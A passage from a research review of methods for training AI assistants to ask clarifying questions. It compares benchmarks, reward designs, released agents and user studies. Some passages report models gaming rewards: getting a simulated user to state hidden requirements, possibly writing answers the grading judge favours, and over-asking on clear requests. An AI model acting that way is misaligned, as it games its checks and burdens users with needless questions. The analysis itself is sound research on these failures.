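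Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on programming carried over to Abg-CoQA. CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original Llama. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, rose from about 7 points to 25. But clear questions are far more common in Abg-CoQA. If 12% of the questions are ambiguous, which also fits the published F1 scores here, roughly four in five of CollabLLM's clarifying questions were responses to clear questions.

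### A study with real users

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant worked with one of the three assistants, chosen at random, without knowing which. The participants then rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. These percentages are consistent with 33 people out of 58 and 24 out of 61, a difference only just small enough to be due to chance. The study's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, equals the gap between the two percentages, so it is probably that gap rather than a rise in the average rating. CollabLLM users were also more likely to find the assistant highly engaging, by a slightly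 larger margin (64% to 43%).

People using CollabLLM also finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the prompted one. This is good evidence that questions don't have to slow people down in a long writing task. But every participant had to continue for at least eight turns, so nobody could stop after a quick first draft. The result is little evidence about short requests, where a question adds relatively more time.

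The comments suggest that the choice of questions mattered. One person complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", while a CollabLLM user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". The study did not include a model trained on the same tasks with immediate rewards, so it shows that people liked the trained assistant but not whether looking ahead was the reason.

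### Checklists of missing details

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used checklists to test and train models. To build their benchmark, AskBench, they had a language model remove important details from existing exam questions. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The removed details form a checklist. In a second part, the questions contain added false claims that the assistant must correct. Each part has 400 questions from maths, medicine, science and general reasoning.

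In the test, another model, Qwen3-30B, acts as both judge and user. It first classifies each of the assistant's messages as a question or a final answer. It grades final answers and replies to questions as the user, revealing only what the assistant asked about. The assistant has three turns and must give a final answer by the last one.

The table gives the results for missing details, as percentages. "All details obtained" is the share of final answers given after the user had supplied everything on the checklist. The first three models had no special training or prompt, and the last two are trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

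| Model | Correct | All details obtained | Asked after getting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.2 | 21.4 | 0.3 |
| Prompted to ask like an expert | 49.1 | 50.3 | 2.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.5 | 57.9 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 67.9 | 3.0 |

Gemini obtained every detail in only 12% of cases but answered 57% correctly. So it was often right without everything on the checklist, either because the missing details didn't matter or because it guessed well. In an audit of 50 of these questions, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed information was not strictly decisive. The low figures for obtaining details therefore overstate how often Gemini and GPT-4.1 needed to ask.

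Reinforcement learning used the same loop, with these rewards on each turn before the last:

- −2 for a final answer;
- −0.8 for a question about nothing on the checklist;
- 0.8 for a question about some of the missing details;
- 1 for a question about all of them.

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and another question −2. This training raised Qwen's accuracy from 33% to 62%, and a different judge also scored the trained model well above the original. But a prompt alone raised accuracy to 49%, more than half of the improvement from training. Training also raised accuracy on a separate set of underspecified maths problems, from 32% to 54%.

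As printed, the rewards penalise an answer on an early turn even if the assistant already has every detail. This could encourage it to keep asking until its turns run out. The model trained on missing details mostly avoided this. A second model, trained to correct false claims, asked a redundant question in 46% of the conversations with false claims. It answered correctly in 55% of those conversations, compared with 63% for the model trained on missing details.

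Training on incomplete requests made the model less likely to answer complete ones directly. In a separate test, the share of clear tasks it handled without asking a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published percentages fit a test with only eight clear tasks, in which case the trained model handled five of them without asking.

Other results should be read with caution. On complete medical exam questions, with no conversation, Qwen's accuracy rose from 65% to 94% in one trained version and 99% in the other. On graduate-level science questions, the second version went from 31% to 78%, ahead of GPT-4.1's 70%. Learning to ask can't explain these gains, because the questions already included all the necessary information. The training data may have overlapped with the tests, or the model may have learned to write answers that its judge accepted, since the same judge supplied both the rewards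 and the grades. Zhao and colleagues used other judges to check the results for conversations about missing details, but not these scores.

### Hidden information as the reward

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded the assistant for its questions and did not grade any final answer during training. They used writing tasks described by professionals in 25 fields, such as writing a plan for teaching maths to young children. The assistant saw the aim and the basic facts, while a simulated user also saw the procedure and the requirements for the finished document.

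The assistant can ask up to five questions. After each one, the simulated user lists the sentences it would rely on to reply. The reward for that question is 1 if any of those sentences comes from the hidden text and 0 otherwise. PPO trained Qwen2.5 7B with these rewards. In testing, GPT-4o wrote every final document, so any difference between the Qwen versions came from the conversation, not their writing.

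The score was the share of the hidden requirements that the document met. It was 0.50 when the original Qwen asked the questions, 0.65 when the trained one did, and 0.51 when GPT-4o did. Supervised fine-tuning on invented conversations lowered Qwen's score to 0.46, while GPT-4o reached 0.57 after training on questions from transcripts of real meetings.

The examples suggest that the reward trained Qwen to get the simulated user to do the assistant's work. For the maths lessons, one of its questions begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which is close to what the teacher wanted the assistant to work out. The simulated user can recite the procedure from its hidden text, but a real teacher might reasonably object to being asked. The hidden text also includes the requirements behind the final score, so a question that extracts them raises the score even if a real user could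 not have stated them.

Three people with graduate-level backgrounds compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained Qwen and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They preferred Qwen's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%, and rated the rest as ties. They preferred Qwen's outlines of the final document 50% of the time and o3-mini's 22%. The paper's claims that people favoured its model by "42%" and "28%" refer to the differences between these percentages.

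But Huang and colleagues told the annotators to prefer questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session over ones that simply clarify details. The annotators also read the questions without having to answer them, so their preference is weak evidence that the questions would help someone writing a lesson plan.

### Choosing to ask and using the reply

Several of these results suggest that asking is only part of the problem. Su and Healey also fine-tuned models on PACIFIC, and concluded from them that the main obstacle is answering correctly after the user has clarified. Their models asked clarifying questions on most of the ambiguous requests but on only about 1% of the clear ones. That is far more selective than CollabLLM was on Abg-CoQA, but the task is narrower, since the missing detail in the examples from PACIFIC is typically a year or a row of the table.

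The models also did badly on clear requests. Llama answered 38% of these correctly, compared with 28% of the ambiguous requests for which it had rightly asked a clarifying question. For Qwen, the figures were 36% and 18%. Much of the models' difficulty in answering after the user replies must therefore come from working with financial tables rather than from using the reply.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how much each improvement would help. Llama currently gets 19% of ambiguous requests right from start to finish. That would rise to 28% if it always asked when it should but its answers were no better. It would rise to 26% (0.68 × 0.38) if Llama still asked about only 68% of ambiguous requests but then answered as well as it does on clear ones. The two improvements would therefore help Llama about equally. Qwen's total would rise from 13% to 18% if it always asked when it should,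 and to 25% if its answers improved instead, so Su and Healey's conclusion fits Qwen better.

More training material of the same kind helped only a little. Adding one invented exchange to each training conversation raised Llama's overall accuracy from 34% to 38%, and longer additions raised it to about 40%. Training on GPT-4o's one-sentence reasons for asking or answering made results worse, with Llama's accuracy after a correct decision to ask falling from 28% to 14%.

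Su and Healey did not try training on simulated continuations, which improved this skill in ACT. STaR-GATE's results also fit their view, since most of its gain disappeared when the original model wrote the answers.

Larger models seem able to use a good reply but often don't ask the question that would bring it out. In Dai and colleagues' shopping test, the typical model's success rate doubled when it received conversations in which a person had asked the questions. GPT-4o also wrote better documents when the trained Qwen asked the questions. Small models often can't use a good reply, so the main limit probably depends on the model, though the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

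### What the methods require

The methods need different materials, and none of them runs on ordinary chat logs alone.

| Method | Needed in advance | What the simulated user knows | Simulation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | Requests, descriptions of people and a model to write gold answers | The description | Ten conversations per pair, up to 125,000 a round |
| ACT | Conversations with ask-or-answer labels and correct answers | Not specified in the main description | Only when the model rightly chooses to ask |
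| CollabLLM | A target article, a tested program or a maths solution | The goal | Three continuations for each candidate reply |
| AskBench training | Questions with known answers, and a model to write checklists | The complete question and checklist | Eight conversations per request, about 256,000 in all |
| Huang and colleagues | Detailed task descriptions from professionals | The procedure and requirements | Up to five questions per task |

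ACT needs the most human judgement but the fewest examples. STaR-GATE is the easiest to extend to new requests because a language model writes both the descriptions and the answers, but this also makes its standard for a good reply the least reliable. The other methods rely on known solutions or requirements, which many chat requests don't have. For instance, a developer could make a checklist for a cover letter only by deciding beforehand what the applicant wants.

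The amount of computation is harder to compare. Both Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on eight data-centre GPUs. The simulated user and the judge add to the computation, because every question requires at least one more reply from another model. CollabLLM limits this by simulating only two turns ahead, which Wu and colleagues found to be a good balance between performance and computation.

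CollabLLM is the only one of these assistants that real users tried. Huang and colleagues had people compare finished outputs, while the main results for STaR-GATE, ACT, AskBench and Su and Healey's models come from simulated users and automatic scoring. People notice faults that a simulation can miss. One participant in the CollabLLM study complained that the assistant had asked for information they had already given. A simulated user would have given it again, and the interactivity judge might have counted the question in the assistant's favour.

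## How training to ask produces too many questions

Training an assistant to ask clarifying questions can replace guessing with over-asking, where the assistant asks about requests that were already clear. The cause may lie in the training examples, the way training scores a conversation, or the simulated users. For example, a simulated user who answers the same question twice without complaint gives the assistant no reason to avoid repeating itself.

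### Where the extra questions come from

If every request in the training data calls for a question, the model never has to recognise a clear request. M R and colleagues trained on data like this, removing between 1 and 15 details from every image description. Zhao and colleagues also trained on incomplete requests, and their model began to ask questions about some clear tasks too.

Training on examples of clarifying questions doesn't always make a model ask too many. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 on about 1,300 conversations built around clarifying questions, and the resulting models asked no questions in testing.

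A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize questions. With the earlier penalties of 0.1 for each question the user has to answer and 0.5 for each wrong guess that has to be repaired, the assistant should ask which sport "football" means only if it is less than 80% sure. Without a penalty for questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever there is any doubt, so an assistant that is 99% sure would still ask.

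But a reward that permits extra questions doesn't necessarily produce them. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, their model asked on 8.7% of ambiguous requests and 3.5% of clear ones. Training had started from the fine-tuned model that never asked, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen questions that a model asks during training.

Simulated users add to the problem because they are more patient and more reliable than people. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) had people look for products using a system that asked them questions. They answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the target product's description.

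Errors like these can make asking worse than guessing. If 15% of replies to the football question were wrong, the average penalty for asking would be 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.175. When seven in ten users mean soccer, the average penalty for guessing soccer is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With a simulated user who always answers correctly, asking would look better than guessing because its penalty would be only 0.1.

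M R and colleagues trained one version of their assistant with patient users, who answered everything, and another with impatient users, who could stop at any point. When the test users were impatient and the number of questions was fixed in advance, the version trained with impatient users recovered 66% of the hidden details, compared with 69% for the version trained with patient users. When the test users were patient and the assistant could choose when to stop, the version trained with impatient users asked 4.8 fewer questions than there were hidden details, while the other asked 1.9 fewer.

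Training with impatient users therefore seems to have made the model ask fewer questions, but not better ones. This is probably because the program chose each user's patience at random before the conversation began, so a pointless question was no more likely to end the conversation than a useful one.

### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and what to ask

Li and colleagues designed CIGAsk to teach a model both when to ask and what to ask. They tested it mainly on PACIFIC, the collection of conversations about financial tables. In one example, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. To simulate the user, they give GPT-4o a clear version of the request but not the answer, and instruct it not to mention any figures. This makes hints less of a problem than with simulated users that are given the answer.

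The model may ask up to three questions before it answers. Its reward is

F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus,

where F1 here runs from 0 to 1. The information gain measures how much the user's reply helps:

information gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it).

A frozen copy of the model computes P. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or 1.1, and the reward for the question is 0.33. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" may only lead the user to repeat the request, in which case the reward is about zero. The program limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2, so the reward for a question is at most 0.6.

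Training compares these gains only with the gains from other questions about the same request. In principle, the model therefore learns from this term which question to ask, but not whether to ask one. That decision depends on the bonus, which uses PACIFIC's human labels of which requests are ambiguous.

| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

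Li and colleagues put a zero in the last cell because they didn't want to pay the model merely for not asking. This also makes needless questions cheaper. On an ambiguous request, asking is worth 0.6 more than not asking, but on a clear request it is worth only 0.3 less. Suppose the model thinks a request has probability *a* of being ambiguous. Leaving aside the quality of the answer, asking pays when

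0.6*a* > 0.3(1 − *a*),

which means when *a* is above one-third. If a direct answer to a clear request also earned +0.3, the threshold would be one-half. The bonus doesn't depend on the number of questions either, so a second needless question costs no more than one.

The table shows the results on PACIFIC. The last column is calculated from the asking rates and the share of ambiguous requests (16%). All rows use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 unless another model is listed.

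| Version | F1 | Asked on ambiguous (%) | Asked on clear (%) | Questions that were needless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Prompted to ask first | 0.177 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.581 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 68 |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 53 |
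| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 | 53 |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 | 61 |
| CIGAsk, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.673 | 53.9 | 17.9 | 64 |
| CIGAsk, Gemma 2 9B | 0.774 | 81.3 | 3.1 | 17 |

Asking every time nearly halved the prompted model's score. Most of that loss must have come from clear requests, since they make up 84% of the total. When the prompt let the model choose, it asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones, so choosing at random when to ask would have worked slightly better. Its F1 was still higher than when it answered directly, probably because this prompt also had it reason before answering.

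CIGAsk has the best score, but better questions account for only part of the improvement. A model trained with no reward for its questions reached 0.683 while hardly asking any. Adding the two signals raised the score by another 0.11.

Each signal mostly worked as intended. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. Its questions also failed about twice as often, typically because it wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request instead of asking. Without information gain, F1 after a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700, but the model also asked about only 16.7% of clear requests, compared with 26.0% for the full method. The full method was therefore more accurate but asked more needless questions.

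The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from one training run. Li and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5. Both gave an F1 of 0.70, well below the 0.795 at 0.3, and both led to fewer questions on clear requests. Increasing the bonus should not change behaviour in one direction and then reverse it, so chance may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues also chose 0.3 based on these results from the same test requests, which favours the published version.

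### Why most of the questions can be needless

When most requests are clear, most of a model's questions can be needless even if it asks more often about ambiguous requests. Of 1,000 requests to PACIFIC's assistant, 160 are ambiguous and 840 are clear. A model that asks for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests (roughly 140) and 26% of the clear ones (218) asks needless questions 61% of the time.

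In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are ambiguous, *h* the clarification rate on ambiguous requests and *f* the rate on clear ones,

share of questions that are needless = (1 − *b*)*f* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If 16% of requests need a clarifying question, an assistant has to ask more than 5.25 times as often on those requests as on the rest for most of its questions to be needed. CIGAsk asks only 3.4 times as often, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

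On a test with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear requests, only 23% of the same model's questions would be needless. The share would rise to half if 23% of requests were underspecified, as Herlihy and colleagues estimated for one public collection, and to 85% if only one request in 20 were ambiguous. A test with many ambiguous requests can therefore make an assistant seem far less irritating than it would be in ordinary use.

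The bonus table may explain some of CIGAsk's needless questions. If a model asks whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one-third, up to two-thirds of its questions can be needless, even if it judges those chances perfectly. But the Gemma 2 version used the same bonus and asked only 26 needless questions per 1,000 requests, along with 130 needed ones. It could evidently tell clear requests from ambiguous ones much more reliably, so it had fewer doubtful cases.

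*Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another. Whether a question is needed therefore depends partly on the user, and a label of "clear" may not hold for everyone.

Li and colleagues also checked whether CIGAsk asked too often on trivia questions, which it had not been trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in the TriviaQA collection and 9.4% of those in NQ-Open, rates they describe as conservative. The NQ-Open rate may be too low, since Min and colleagues found more than half of that collection's questions ambiguous. In one NQ-Open example, a user wanted to know who had won an Oscar "this month", and CIGAsk asked, "Which year are you asking about?"

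### Giving the question a price

CIGAsk fixes the cost of a needless question during training, although a driver using a voice assistant and someone at a desk may feel that cost differently. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues instead include the cost in the prompt. They train the assistant to maximise

reward = F1 − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (words in the final answer),

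with F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompt for each conversation gives the values of *α* and *β*. The assistant can answer, list answers for several readings, or ask one question and then do either.

Suppose seven in ten users who send the football request mean soccer, and a right answer is worth 100. Measured against a bare two-word answer, the choices are worth

- 70 for guessing soccer;
- 100 − *α* for asking;
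- 100 − 7*β* for naming a player in each sport, which takes about seven extra words.

At *α* = 20 and *β* = 0.1, naming both players scores highest, at 99.3. If *β* rises to 5, naming both scores only 65, and asking scores highest, at 80. If nine in ten users meant soccer, guessing would score highest at these values, at 90. With *α* = 20, guessing and asking break even at 80% certainty, the same as with the penalties used earlier.

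To train the assistant, the program samples many conversations about each request under nine combinations of penalties. It finds the sequence of actions that scores highest on average across all readings of the request, then fine-tunes the assistant on the best conversations that follow that sequence. Averaging across readings prevents a sequence from being chosen because of a lucky guess. Training starts with Gemma 2 9B and repeats these steps three times.

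The table shows how often the trained model and two prompted Gemini models asked for clarification on AmbigQA questions at each penalty for asking. All three models' prompts included the penalties.

| Model | Free (%) | Price 2 (%) | Price 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24 | 34 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34 | 30 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55 | 43 | 18 |

The penalty for asking affected the trained model's behaviour much more than Gemini 3 Flash's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose. At penalties not used in training, the trained model's clarification rate was between its rates at the neighbouring penalties.

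The model was less reliable on individual requests. When the penalty for asking a question on PACIFIC rose from 0 to 20, 58% of the changes the model made to its use of questions were correct, and it made 62% of the changes it should have made. On AmbigQA, the figures were 49% and 45%.

Berant and colleagues also measured what happened when the untrained Gemma always asked before answering. On ambiguous requests, its F1 rose by 2 points on AmbigQA and 10 on PACIFIC. The average gain on AmbigQA therefore only just offset a penalty of 2 points per question. On clear requests, F1 fell by about 4 and 3 points respectively, so needless questions made the answers slightly worse as well as delaying them.

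After training, the steerable model still asked about 26% of clear requests on AmbigQA and 21% on PACIFIC, compared with 40% and 43% of ambiguous ones. These averages include conversations in which questions carried no penalty, so some of the needless questions did not lower the reward. Li and colleagues conclude that CIGAsk is more selective because, with the same base model, it asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones on PACIFIC. But the steerable model was also responding to penalties of up to 20, which should stop it from asking about many ambiguous requests. A fairer comparison would use a single penalty value.

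The methods differ in how much a question must improve the answer to be worth asking. The table shows every score on a scale of 0 to 100 to make the methods comparable.

| Method | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer only | Any |
| Tie-break in favour of direct answers | Any |
| CollabLLM's token penalty | 5 points for 100 tokens of question and reply |
| CIGAsk's bonus, clear request | 30 points |
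| CIGAsk's bonus, ambiguous request | None, unless asking lowers the score by more than 60 |
| Price in the prompt | 0, 2 or 20 points in training |

A tie-break stops only questions that don't improve the answer at all, which may be one reason Zhang and colleagues' model still averaged 1.56 assistant turns. A fixed penalty stops more questions but applies the same trade-off to everyone. CIGAsk's penalty also depends on ambiguity labels, which few chat logs have. Training with variable penalties requires a list of the possible readings and their answers, and somebody must also choose the penalty. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback but leave that for later work.

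### Over-asking in released models

Most evidence that released models ask too many questions comes from agents, which carry out long tasks with software and can stop to ask the user questions. An interruption may be more disruptive there than in a chat, because the work waits for the reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from tasks in three existing agent tests, producing 285 incomplete versions. A simulated user could supply the missing details if asked.

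GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81–97% of its attempts, depending on the test. A language model judged the attempts that contained questions and found excessive clarification in 38% of GPT-5.2's, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also faulted the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of these attempts. Across the models, the most common fault was packing several questions into one.

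Asking more questions didn't always bring more success. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and Sonnet 0.8, but being able to ask raised each model's completion rate by 32 percentage points. On a test of repairing code, however, GPT-5.2's frequent questions helped raise its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%.

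These figures don't measure how often the models would ask about a complete task, because every task was missing something. In about a quarter of the tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail themselves, and those tasks are the closest in the study to clear requests.

GPT-5.2 also asked repeatedly in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). In sessions where it asked questions, it averaged 1.71 rounds and sometimes reached five, while Claude always stopped after one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%. The study's examples suggest that badly chosen questions didn't cause this gap. GPT-5.2 asked whether "Q1" meant the financial or the calendar year, which is more precise than Claude's question about what format the user would like. The models differ in many other ways, so the gap in success rates is weak evidence about the effect of asking.

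*Asking What Matters* (2026) gives better evidence that some questions are unnecessary. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about software tasks, rewarding questions that mattered to the task and that a user could realistically answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

Describing the user's situation in the prompt can also reduce asking. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet three descriptions of the user and counted its questions over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. Sonnet asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and its score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than with nobody to ask. It asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points when told that the user was a busy executive. The waiting user therefore drew 142 more questions but added only 8.9 points, about half the gain per question that Sonnet got with the executive.

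Sonnet adjusted appropriately to a description of the user's patience in words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted in the wrong direction to a numerical penalty for asking. The models and tasks differ, but a sentence may be easier for a model to follow than a coefficient. Instructions in words can still fail. In *Grounding Gaps*, GPT-3.5 asked more follow-up questions than people did, even though its prompt warned against asking too many.

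### How people react to being asked

People seem to tolerate a few good questions well. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on everyday decisions, participants rated the usefulness of the two clarifying questions at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Only 17% agreed that answering them was an extra effort, while 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. But on a separate trust questionnaire, they scored no higher than participants who were asked no clarifying questions.

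Participants who had answered the questions also accepted more of the recommendations unchanged, which saved some work later. But each person answered two questions to avoid, on average, about one-seventh of a later request, so the questions added more turns than they saved. A penalty for each turn would therefore have discouraged these questions, even though the people who answered them were more satisfied.

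Those questions were unusually good. The researchers generated three candidates for each decision, and two researchers independently rated the candidates and kept the best. Each question offered two options with a benefit and a drawback, so participants didn't have to compose a reply. The experiment therefore measures how people react to useful questions that are easy to answer, but not how much a needless question burdens them.

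M R and colleagues had 76 participants try to recreate a picture by describing it to an assistant, which could ask up to 15 questions. Participants could stop the questions at any point. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the original model. The trained assistant's results were also closer to the target picture.

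Asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily mean less effort for the user. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's replies about 17 words longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. With a penalty per question, this would score as an improvement even if the user read and wrote more. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough, which would explain why a simulated user with random patience was a poor stand-in for real people.

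In web search, a clarifying question typically appears beside the results, so people can easily ignore it. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used such a question than in the search engine's sessions overall. But those people chose to use the question, presumably because it looked helpful, and the comparison leaves out people who found it useless.

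The wording of a question matters too. According to the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), people are more likely to respond to specific questions in web search. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that longer questions and questions focused on one aspect of the search were both associated with higher satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which good questions improved people's search performance and poor ones hindered it.

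A chat assistant that asks before answering can't make its question optional, as a web search engine can. The survey makes this point about voice assistants, which must decide at each step whether to ask or answer. Results from web search therefore probably understate how annoying a needless question is in a chat.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment could measure that annoyance with a small change. Some participants would get two useful questions, and others would get those two plus one already answered in their request. The difference in satisfaction and time would indicate how large the penalty for a needless question should be. So far, researchers have mostly chosen that penalty themselves. On a scale where a right answer is worth 100, Kuhn and colleagues set it at 20, Li and colleagues at 30, and Berant and colleagues at anything from 0 to 20.
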